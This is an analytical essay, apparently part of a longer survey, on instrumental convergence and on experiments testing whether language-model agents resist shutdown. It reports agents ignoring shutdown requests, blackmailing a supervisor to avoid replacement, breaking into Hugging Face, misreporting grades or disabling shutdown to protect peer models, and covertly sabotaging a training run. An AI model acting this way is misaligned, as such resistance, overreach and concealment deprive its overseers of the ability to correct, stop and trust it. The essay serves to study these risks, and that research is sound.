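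A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that choosing among worlds with random values doesn't resemble gaining a resource. Resources are useful because of what an agent can do with them later, and a model can't show this unless the decision it describes includes those later choices.

Suppose Sia can either choose between two outcomes now, or first get more money and then choose among four others. If getting the money is free and certain to work, two-thirds of random desires favour getting it. If the attempt has a 50 per cent chance of failing and leaving her with a single outcome she didn't choose, only 45 per cent of random desires favour trying. So the reply is correct that resources can matter in such a model, but whether most goals favour pursuing them depends on the costs and risks.

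### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney wants a result that depends less on the details of the agent's goal and situation. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time, whereas Tarsney allows any utility function over a finite set of final outcomes. He represents the agent's situation as a tree in which each path leads through choices and chance events to one of those outcomes.

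He calls something a convergent instrumental goal, roughly, if an agent with a random final goal would be more likely than not to pursue it. He makes this precise in three ways, some stronger than others. To represent ignorance of the agent's goal, he requires that any goal be as probable as the one produced by swapping its utilities for two outcomes, and that every range of goals have some probability above zero.

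In this framework, a position's value depends on the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, it is at least as good for any goal. Tarsney gives several definitions of power and shows that power is a convergent instrumental goal under each, though to different degrees.

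He then proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. The problem arises when each option offers something that the other doesn't. Suppose there are seven possible outcomes, and the agent has two options:

- Option A lets it choose between outcomes 1 and 2.
- Option B has an 80 per cent chance of letting it choose among outcomes 3 to 6, and a 20 per cent chance of leaving it with outcome 7.

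If the agent wants one of the seven outcomes, with a utility of 1, and values the rest at 0, option B has an average expected utility of about 0.49, compared with 0.29 for option A. If the agent instead wants to avoid one outcome, with a utility of 0, and values the rest at 1, option A is better. It always gives the agent a utility of 1, because at least one of its two outcomes is acceptable, while option B averages about 0.97. Both calculations treat all seven outcomes alike. Which option gives the agent more power therefore depends on whether it has something to achieve or something to avoid.

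Tarsney argues that predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could guarantee any outcome, so no goal would give it a reason to prefer a different position. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting whichever of the seven outcomes it chose would have an expected utility of at least 0.99. If it wants one particular outcome, this is better than option A in five cases out of seven.

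Even then, an agent with an easily satisfied goal has little reason to seek power. If it only wants to avoid one of the seven outcomes, it can be certain of doing so with option A, so a 99 per cent chance of unlimited choice can't be an improvement.

### One particular resource

We don't need to count possible goals for an agent whose goal is known, such as the coin agent. If an agent's goal is unknown, the number of possible goals that favour keeping and gaining a resource is much higher for some resources than for others.

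Suppose an agent will later choose among ten outcomes, and only two of them require the ledger network. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a reason to protect the network under only 20 per cent of possible goals. All ten outcomes require the agent to stay on. If shutdown is added as an eleventh outcome, equally likely to be the favourite, the agent has a reason to stay on under about 91 per cent of goals. A general resource such as money would fall somewhere in between, depending on how many outcomes required it.

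The case for expanding a resource is even weaker. If three machines are enough to reach any of the ten outcomes, a fourth gives the agent no new options, so the agent needs some other reason to acquire it.

It also matters whether the agent could get the resource later. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the two states have almost the same POWER when γ is close to 1. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that can always rent or return a machine immediately therefore gains very little POWER by having one now.

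An agent has more reason to avoid a loss when it is permanent. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. The robot can break the vase at any time but can never restore it, so most goals favour not breaking it immediately. But this is only a reason to delay the loss. Suppose an agent starts with a full tank of diesel and could finish with the tank at any of many levels, each equally likely to be part of its favourite outcome. Only one of those levels is full, so most goals favour burning some of the fuel eventually.

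## Does a resource's usefulness mean that a trained agent will pursue it?

A trained agent may leave a resource alone even if that resource would be useful under most possible goals. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* therefore divides the instrumental convergence thesis into claims that need separate arguments. One is that certain things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of goals. Another is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Predictions of disaster require the stronger claim that many agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if the agents succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

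In Bostrom's wording, the claim that agents will pursue a resource follows from its usefulness. Thorstad finds that many later authors state only the claim about usefulness, then assume or argue that pursuit follows. He thinks this step is hard to justify because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. For example, he has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

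The strength of a competing value matters, just as the size of the penalty for ignoring a shutdown request does. Suppose each coin adds 1 to the coin agent's utility, but the agent also cares about other account holders, so robbing them subtracts 500. Robbing them for 200 coins would lower its utility by 300, even if nobody found out, but robbing them for 10,000 would raise it by 9,500.

In this second case, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", the agent values some achievable amount of one goal so highly that it outweighs the harm. He also describes "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent gives far too little weight to the harm, as it would if the robbery subtracted only 5. He introduces these terms because a small fault in an agent's goals isn't enough to cause a disaster. For example, an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

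If the coin agent's target saturated, so that coins beyond the first 400 added nothing, no theft could outweigh the 500.

### Whether training supplies strong enough values

Designers often reward a substitute for what they want. In one of Thorstad's examples, researchers rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them.

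Thorstad doubts that systems with a good understanding of morality and human instructions would make this kind of mistake. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave moral reasons. He also discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He says any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

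An agent that can explain why an action is wrong may still not give that enough weight when it has a task to finish. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in 2026 to complete their assigned tasks. A minority refused to take part and called it unethical. Their refusals suggest that training had supplied a competing value, but that value did not stop the other agents. The incident supports the claim that trained agents pursue useful resources. It leaves open the claim that they would disempower humanity, which is very far from breaking into a company's servers.

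Persuasion's *AI Alignment Is Impossible* argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would have to care about people enough to spare them. It gives the example of a sewer pipe in Washington, DC, that burst after long repair delays, partly because the work might have harmed an endangered bat. Most people who read the story think the repair should have come first. The essay raises the concern that a far more capable AI would see people the way most readers see the bats, and might demolish Phoenix to make room for a solar farm.

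An AI might not need humanlike values to avoid this. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with quite alien motives can follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On this view, the coin agent only has to leave the other accounts alone in the situations it actually meets, whatever odd preferences it has about situations it will never meet.

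Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue a resource just because it is useful. But his examples don't show that trained agents will have competing values strong enough to stop them. How much weight an agent gives to harm depends on what it learned in training.

### Reward and the learned goal

In his 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward and no pizza over the pizza and no reward.

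His argument that training with rewards need not produce such an agent is easiest to follow in REINFORCE, a simple training method. Suppose the coin agent can trade or wait, and a number θ determines the probability p that it trades:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Each time the agent trades and receives a reward R, the training program changes θ to

θ + α × R × (1 − p)

Here α controls the size of the change. If θ starts at 0, the agent initially trades half the time. With α and R both equal to 1, one rewarded trade raises θ to 0.5 and p to about 0.62, and a second raises p to about 0.71.

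The reward appears only in the training program's formula, which only makes the agent more likely to repeat what it has just done. The agent doesn't have to observe the reward, and nothing in the formula makes the agent want more of it. Turner therefore suggests on his website, TurnTrout, replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". He says he wrote the original post because prominent thinkers were predicting disaster from reward-seeking agents and seemed to assume that reinforcement learning produces such agents by definition.

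Suppose the agent could also earn a reward of a million by overwriting the file that records its balance. If it never tries this during training, the million never enters the formula and doesn't affect what the agent learns. If it overwrites the file once by accident, the update could make it almost certain to do so again. Whether the agent happens to find the reward therefore matters much more than how large the reward is.

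Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the post to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used successor. These methods adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without requiring it to predict the results of its actions. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, an agent could learn to predict the reward each plan will bring and then carry out the plan with the highest predicted reward. If its predictions were accurate, it would overwrite the file even if it had never done so before.

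Nobody can therefore read an agent's goal from its reward alone, and the stated objective has the same problem. Suppose the user tells the coin agent to hold as many coins as possible on 31 December, and an observer thinks it could have learned any of three goals:

- With a probability of 60 per cent, it wants coins on that date. It will protect the network until then and let it fail afterwards.
- With a probability of 25 per cent, it wants a high number in the file. It will protect the file and ignore the network.
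- With a probability of 15 per cent, it wants to make trades. It will protect the network for as long as it can trade there, including after the deadline.

The observer should put the probability that the agent will protect the network in December at 75 per cent rather than 100. There is a 15 per cent chance that it will still protect the network in January, when the user's instruction gives it no reason to. All three goals could have produced the same behaviour in training.

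### Behaviour that serves no consistent goal

An agent may also pursue a resource that is of no use to it. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that training could give a model a tendency to seek power whether or not power serves its goals. The model might be very good at tasks with a clear result, such as breaking into a computer, but bad at judging whether the break-in advances a larger plan. It could then carry out a dangerous step in a plan that had no plausible chance of working. Taylor expects this risk to arrive earlier than the risk from systems that seek power rationally.

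Other failures may have no consistent direction. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers gave AI models the same problems many times and separated errors that always went the same way from errors that varied between attempts. For example, if the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a consistent error. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, 16, but its average answer is correct.

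The researchers found that errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. They predict that future systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne accepts the measurements but not the conclusions for governance, partly because the method needs well-defined right answers, which real deployments often lack.

The measurements also don't show whether an agent will protect a resource. An agent could give inconsistent answers to hard mathematics problems and still keep its network running in every trial. Its actions could also vary while its aim stays the same, for example if it repairs the network in one trial and buys a second site in the next.

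AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that incoherent agents may also come under pressure to become more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers coins to dollars, dollars to euros, and euros to coins, and will pay a small fee for each exchange it prefers. It can keep trading in this circle until it has nothing left. If the agent or the people who built it notice this, they have a reason to change its preferences. But that pressure wouldn't determine which consistent goal the agent ended up with.

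### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a separate objection to Bostrom's claim that agents have a reason to preserve their present goals. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has at the time. Suppose the coin agent wants coins until 31 October and dollars from 1 November. If it does what it can to get coins in October and dollars in November, it always takes the means to its current goal, so changing its goal is not a failure of means-end rationality.

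The natural reply is that the agent can act before its goal changes. Suppose it has 100 coins on 31 October and knows that, once its goal changes, it will sell them all. It can pay 2 coins to block the change. On 31 October it still wants to have coins in December, and blocking the change would leave it with 98 instead of none, so an expected utility maximiser would pay. The timing objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that a goal's disappearance is irrational in itself than against the prediction that an agent will resist a change it can foresee. Even if the objection fully succeeded, it would remove only one of Bostrom's five categories. The agent would have the same reason as before to protect the network for as long as it wanted coins.

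At least one trained model has reasoned about how training might change it. In *Misaligned!*, Zvi quotes a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned without prompting that a bad action during training could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. Apollo detected this reasoning in only one or two of every thousand runs. Apollo considers it worrying because a model needs such reasoning to fake good behaviour during training, although in these cases the model was thinking about how to avoid becoming worse.

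### What counts as promoting a goal?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that the instrumental convergence argument depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support its alarming conclusions. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would be under some baseline. Suppose the ledger has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the coin agent does nothing, 95 per cent if it pays for repairs and 99 per cent if it pays for a second site, and it can afford only one. Repairs make survival more likely if the baseline is doing nothing, but less likely if the baseline is paying for the second site.

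An action that raised the chance of achieving a goal from 90 to 90.001 per cent would count as promoting that goal, though the agent might have little reason to take it. So even if gaining power promotes nearly every goal in this sense, agents may usually have better options.

A defender of the argument can avoid choosing a baseline by dropping the word "promotes", because an expected utility maximiser only compares its actions with one another. But the defender then has to say what the other actions are and how much the agent would give up by taking each one, and can no longer infer "most agents will seek power" directly from "power promotes most goals".

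### Is the thesis too vague to have predicted anything?

Arepo (2026) argues more broadly, in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, that writers have used the term so loosely that it may never have produced a meaningful prediction about the world. Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, suspects that no definition can fix this. Even on the most charitable reading Arepo can find, the thesis performs much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should. Arepo also groups it with other sweeping predictions made before any evidence was available, which have usually turned out wrong.

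Bostrom's statement is open to this charge. It refers to "a wide range" of goals and "many" agents without giving a number for either, so it is hard to say what would count against it. Turner partly agrees about the early arguments. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, posted as TurnTrout, he places a well-known online debate in a "pre-theoretic era" and says it lacked formal grounding, which he thinks his later definitions supply. Those definitions are not yet predictions about trained systems, because they do not specify which goals training produces.

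Turner also thinks people confuse two claims, which he separates in another essay on TurnTrout. One is that most goals give an AI reasons for similar actions, which depends on how the AI chooses its actions. The other is that most plans that would achieve something very hard are dangerous. That claim is about the plans themselves, and an AI that never considers the dangerous plans, or dislikes them, won't carry them out. Someone who switches between the two claims can seem to have an answer to every objection.

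Arbital describes a more modest use for the thesis. Explorers who found a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables could infer, without knowing the machine's purpose, that an advanced civilisation had built it, because such cables would be useful for many purposes. This kind of inference can make a conclusion more or less probable without making it certain. But it starts from a machine that already exists, whereas a forecaster has to predict what an agent will do.

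The Hugging Face incident shows how easily events can be explained after they happen. Some of the agents ended their own runs to produce information that the others could use. If they had all fought to keep running, a defender of the thesis could have cited self-preservation. Since some stopped, the defender can say that stopping served the goal better, and that the agents that refused to take part had other values. Each explanation may be true, but a defender who relies on all of them hasn't predicted anything. Arepo's charge is therefore fair against the thesis as a general forecast, but weaker against conditional predictions, such as the one that the coin agent will pay 5 coins for a second site but not 15.

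### A version that an experiment could refute

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, deals with vague predictions. Tetlock ties each one to an objective measure and sets a deadline. The instrumental convergence thesis could take this form:

*A trained agent will pay to protect a resource more often when its goal depends on that resource than when it does not, and will stop paying when the price exceeds the gain.*

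Researchers could test this with the second site from the earlier examples, which raises the network's chance of survival from 90 to 99 per cent. The agent has 100 coins and receives one of four tasks:

| What the user asks for | Price of the site | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most coins on 31 December | 5 coins | Buy the site |
| Most coins on 31 December | 15 coins | Keep the coins and don't buy |
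| Most coins today | 5 coins | Keep the coins and don't buy |
| Most dollars on 31 December, with a 3 per cent selling fee | 5 coins | Sell the coins |

The researchers would have to set the margin in advance. With 200 runs of each task, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 10 percentage points, so they could decide that the prediction fails unless the agent buys the site at least 30 points more often in the first task than in any other.

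They would also have to check, before the main test, that the agent knows the coins depend on the network and can work out the gain. Using Turner's definition, they could check the learned goal too by offering the agent a choice between more coins and a higher number in the file. Without these checks, a defender could excuse any failure by saying that the agent didn't understand the situation or wanted something else.

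An agent that bought the site equally often in all four tasks would refute the prediction, even if it protected the network every time. That result would fit Taylor's account better. An agent that passed the checks but never bought the site would also refute the prediction.

Testing one goal can't establish convergence, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with, say, 20 unrelated goals that all depend on the network, such as keeping a land register or counting votes. Someone who doesn't defend the thesis should choose the goals, and the researchers should state beforehand how many of the 20 must show the pattern.

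No experiment can safely test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit directly. Harford describes a project, which Tetlock has joined, that forecasts AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe the smaller disasters, which may tell them something about the risk of larger ones. Researchers could similarly look for swamping on a small scale. In a simulation, they could let the agent rob the other accounts for 10 coins, then 1,000, then 100,000, while keeping the harm to the account holders the same. If the agent refused at 10 and agreed at 100,000, the larger gain would have outweighed its concern for the account holders. If it refused every time, the researchers would know only that 100,000 coins was not enough to outweigh that concern, or that the agent had recognised the simulation.

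## Do language-model agents protect their own operation?

If an agent protects its own operation because its goal depends on continuing to run, it should resist shutdown when stopping would leave its task unfinished, and accept shutdown when the task is complete or another system will do the work equally well. The rate of resistance in a single situation is therefore weak evidence for this explanation. An agent that valued running for its own sake, or copied machines it had read about in novels, might also resist, even when it had nothing left to do.

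Language-model agents are language models that use tools and act over many steps. An instruction to allow shutdown gives such an agent a reason to stop, like the penalty for ignoring shutdown requests in the coin agent's utility function. If the agent still resists, it may be giving its task more weight than the instruction, or it may not have understood which instruction takes priority. Much of the dispute over experiments with these agents is about how to tell the two explanations apart.

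### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known of these experiments. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

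When the user's prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3. Grok 4 was much less responsive:

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it before following any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it (in the system prompt) | 97% |

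Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes the rise from 93 to 97 per cent to stricter wording. Ukranews instead attributes the 97 per cent to putting the command in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. That explanation fits better with Thorstad's figure of 2 per cent for the strictest wording. The rise is small. It is more surprising that putting the command in the system prompt did not lower the figure, since developers usually train models to give the system prompt priority over the user.

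Thorstad finds the high rates of resistance without an instruction unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen, and that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on. The experiment shows that several models will act against a shutdown to finish something as unimportant as a maths exercise, but he is right that it doesn't show that a model would resist shutdown to continue causing a catastrophe.

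### Unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), a Google DeepMind team cited by Thorstad, ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed its resistance to shutdown to the instructions it was given. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to request the problem that would shut it down, so a model that first tried to submit its answers early failed.

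By this measure, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had no instructions about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when the user had told it to allow shutdown. The team then made clear that allowing shutdown mattered more than the maths, and that the way to allow it was to keep requesting problems. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and in all of another 1,000 when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under both versions.

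The most useful comparison kept the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run. Gemini had 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance in that situation is probably below 0.3 per cent. The models had resisted shutdown when it would have kept them from finishing the task, but not once they had finished, as the instrumental explanation predicts.

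The DeepMind team concluded that the models were confused about priorities and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini's written reasoning supports the conclusion about confusion. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply with the original set-up, that reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

But a model can be confused about priorities and also reason instrumentally. If it is unsure whether the maths or the shutdown comes first, and settles on the maths, it then has the same reason to stay on as Omohundro's chess robot. The clearer instructions changed which goal came first, but the model may still have known that it could not finish the maths after being switched off. The result does show that a sentence in the prompt can outweigh that reason in these models. This is reassuring about goals that come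 from a prompt, but less so about goals learned in training, which a new instruction might not displace.

Palisade's researchers accept that clearer instructions usually reduce resistance, but Live Science reports that they still found some and think ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and found it worked less well than its own, so part of the disagreement comes from the prompts.

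Palisade also observed more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result about being wiped and replaced, but the DeepMind models had clear instructions to comply. A weak preference for continuing could visibly affect behaviour only when the instructions leave room for it. Permanent shutdown also rules out returning to the task, so Palisade's observation doesn't show whether the models resisted in order to survive or to finish the task.

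### Requests that an agent can verify

An agent that ignores a message telling it to stop may suspect the message is fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a way to check. They cut off recordings of agents at work and added a request to stop to each one. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for verification that the request carried a trusted operator's digital signature.

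The researchers tested seven recent models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), tasks in a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2), and real conversations between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). They tried six requests at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tests and 1.4 per cent of the developer conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate in any setting, at 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks.

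One of the six requests was a message that the team that wanted the work had cancelled it and would not use the changes. This comes close to the test at the start of this section, because the agent is no longer needed for the task. The rate of non-compliance was lowest for this request in all three settings, although it was the only one without an order to stop. In the developer conversations, the rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop.

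This supports the instrumental explanation, but not decisively. In the same conversations, an emergency halt from a human overseer had a failure rate of 0.4 per cent, even though the task still needed finishing. That is about 14 failures in 3,500 tests, compared with about 10 in 3,500 when the task was removed. A clear source of authority may have reduced failures nearly as much as removing the task did.

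Agents that failed to comply often gave reasons connected with the task. They put finishing it first in 12 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on the setting, and said they had nearly finished in another 5 to 14 per cent. Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its token budget, a limit on how much text it could process, but it treated this as a reason to hurry and apply its fix before the budget ran out. In the bug-fixing tests, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. An agent that cares about finishing would behave this way, because it is more likely to succeed when it has little left to do.

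On the command-line tasks, however, the rate peaked around the middle and fell towards the end. Most of the fall came from Qwen, whose responses became less likely to describe the request as suspicious. Suspicion was the most common reason for non-compliance in that setting, at 39 per cent of cases, but few of the agents that gave this reason used the signature check.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the requests without any means of verification. On the command-line tasks, Qwen then failed to comply 47.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply 23 per cent of the time instead of never. The researchers also tested fake requests by hiding an order to stop inside files that the agent had to read. Qwen obeyed none of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, obeyed 26. Frequent resistance to unverifiable requests can therefore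 be a sign of caution about who is giving the orders.

In the developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so verification did not remove all the resistance. Some of the failures were probably harmless, since in nearly a fifth of them the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The tests also used recordings that the tested model had not necessarily produced, so an agent may have been less attached to the task than it would be to its own work.

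### The threat of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* put agents in a situation where protecting themselves would clearly harm someone. In its best-known scenario, an agent reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The study varied two possible motives for blackmail. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with a goal in the agent's instructions, and in some, the agent faced replacement. The most informative version included only the threat of replacement. The agent had no explicit goal, and it received an email saying that the new model had the same priorities but performed better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

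An agent that cared only about results, and believed the email, should have welcomed the change, just as one of several identical copies of the coin agent has little reason to protect itself. But the agent may not have believed it. Suppose the coin agent expects to earn 200 more coins by 31 December and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its replacement will want something else and earn none. Replacement would then reduce the expected total by 20 coins, so the agent has a reason to resist if resisting would reduce it by less. Some models did object that nobody could verify the new system's priorities. Others hardly considered the replacement, or immediately claimed that preserving themselves was important.

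This result therefore fits the instrumental explanation less well than the maths experiment does. The agent continued to protect its operation after the researchers had removed most of its reason to do so, and distrust explains only some of the cases.

The scenarios were also highly artificial. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* notes that the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, object that if an agent can preserve its goal only by causing harm, choosing harm may just be its way of solving the problem it faces. They also point out that the models sometimes appealed to their value to the organisation rather than to any interest of their own. They rate the overall evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards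 the behaviour but has serious limitations. Their review covers models up to mid-2025.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it had not seen this kind of misalignment in real use of its Claude models. The same article reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases, about 0.4 per cent, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively. That category covers far more than self-preservation.

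### Did the models learn it from stories?

Language models learn first from human writing, including science fiction in which machines fight to stay on, so a model in the blackmail scenario might be continuing a familiar story. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give this as a large part of the explanation for Claude's behaviour. They think Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, had not prepared it to act as an agent, so it fell back on the human writing it first learned from. They came to favour this explanation over another they had considered, that later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.

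In a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a different name, chosen at random, than when it was called Claude, with nothing else changed. An agent protecting its goal would have the same reason to do so under any name. More likely, the name Claude led the model to act more like the character it had been trained to play, though it still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

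The team also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. The stories contained no blackmail and did not resemble the test scenarios, yet they reduced misbehaviour. Training on such stories together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good conduct reduced harmful behaviour less than training it on examples that also gave the reasons. Before this training, the model took the harmful option in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over three scenarios. The rate fell to 15 per cent after training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to do something very similar, and to 3 per cent when the AI in the transcripts also explained its values. A larger set of transcripts with these explanations lowered the rate to about 1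 per cent. A much smaller set, in which the AI only advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

These results show that training text has a large effect on self-preservation, but they don't show that the models were merely acting out a story. Before the extra training, a typical model reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests, that being decommissioned would prevent this, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. Afterwards, it considered the same argument and decided that blackmail was wrong. Kutasov and colleagues may have given the model a stronger competing value without changing its view of what would serve the goal. A model could also have learned the instrumental argument itself from fiction, in which machines often protect themselves to complete a mission.

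The two explanations make different predictions. If models imitate stories, resistance should depend on how dramatic the situation is, whereas if they reason from their goals, it should depend on whether they are needed to achieve them. In the undramatic maths experiment, resistance disappeared when the task was complete. In the dramatic blackmail scenario, it continued even when the agent was hardly needed to achieve the goal. Both mechanisms therefore seem to contribute, and their importance probably varies with the setting.

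*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes the opposite kind of training, in which a model was taught to treat its continued operation as worth preserving, using answers to questions such as whether it was alive. Answers that gave the model a personal stake and listed what a shutdown would destroy, such as unfinished work, had the strongest effect. In one test, the model was working as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. It produced arguments for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone. Training text can therefore lead to arguments for self-preservation even during routine work.

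The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score means little because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and also scored near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Opus 4.5's zero is better evidence because it was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues still caution that this result applies only to the situations they tested.

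### Protecting other models

An agent may also protect something that its task doesn't depend on. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which a model had to carry out a task, such as grading another AI system's work, that could lead to the other system's shutdown. The model had information about its past interactions with this peer, but no instruction to protect it. All eight models in the study sometimes disobeyed their instructions and protected the peer, for example by misreporting its results, and they did so more often when the peer had been cooperative. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash protected a friendly peer 99.7 per cent of the time when it could disable the peer's shutdown.

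That figure may not be stable. Other researchers repeated the experiment with five of the models and found that a friendly history had the same effect in most scenarios, but some of their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points.

The same Fortune article describes work by a Google DeepMind team that found almost no scheming for self-preservation once prompts stopped emphasising the goal's importance. The team said businesses almost never use such emphasis. Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the peer experiments, replied that her team's prompts had not used it either. Both findings can be correct, because an agent that protects itself in order to complete a task should do so less when the task seems less important, whereas a model has no such task-related reason to protect a peer.

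Researchers who repeated the experiment replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested protected the human about as often as the AI, which is evidence against loyalty among machines as the motive. A reluctance to harm a colleague would explain this better. The same reluctance could keep an agent from robbing other account holders, but here it leads the agent to disobey the people in charge.

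Models also protected themselves more often when a peer was mentioned. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports that GPT-4o protected itself in 1 per cent of runs when evaluating itself with its own shutdown at stake, and in 43 per cent when the context included a peer. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 per cent. The instrumental argument doesn't explain such a large increase unless the peer's presence makes the task depend more on the model.

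Newer models have also intervened on behalf of other models. In a fictional scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs an experiment for a research project that plans to remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent has objected and been overruled. In this role, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 trials and concealed the interference in 11. Most of the other models also interfered in some trials, but they nearly always told the team.

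Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they developed this one mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models. Twenty trials are also too few to rule a behaviour out, since a model that never concealed its interference in them could still do so about 16 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 trials that the situation might be a test, and it concealed its interference only slightly more often in those trials than in the others.

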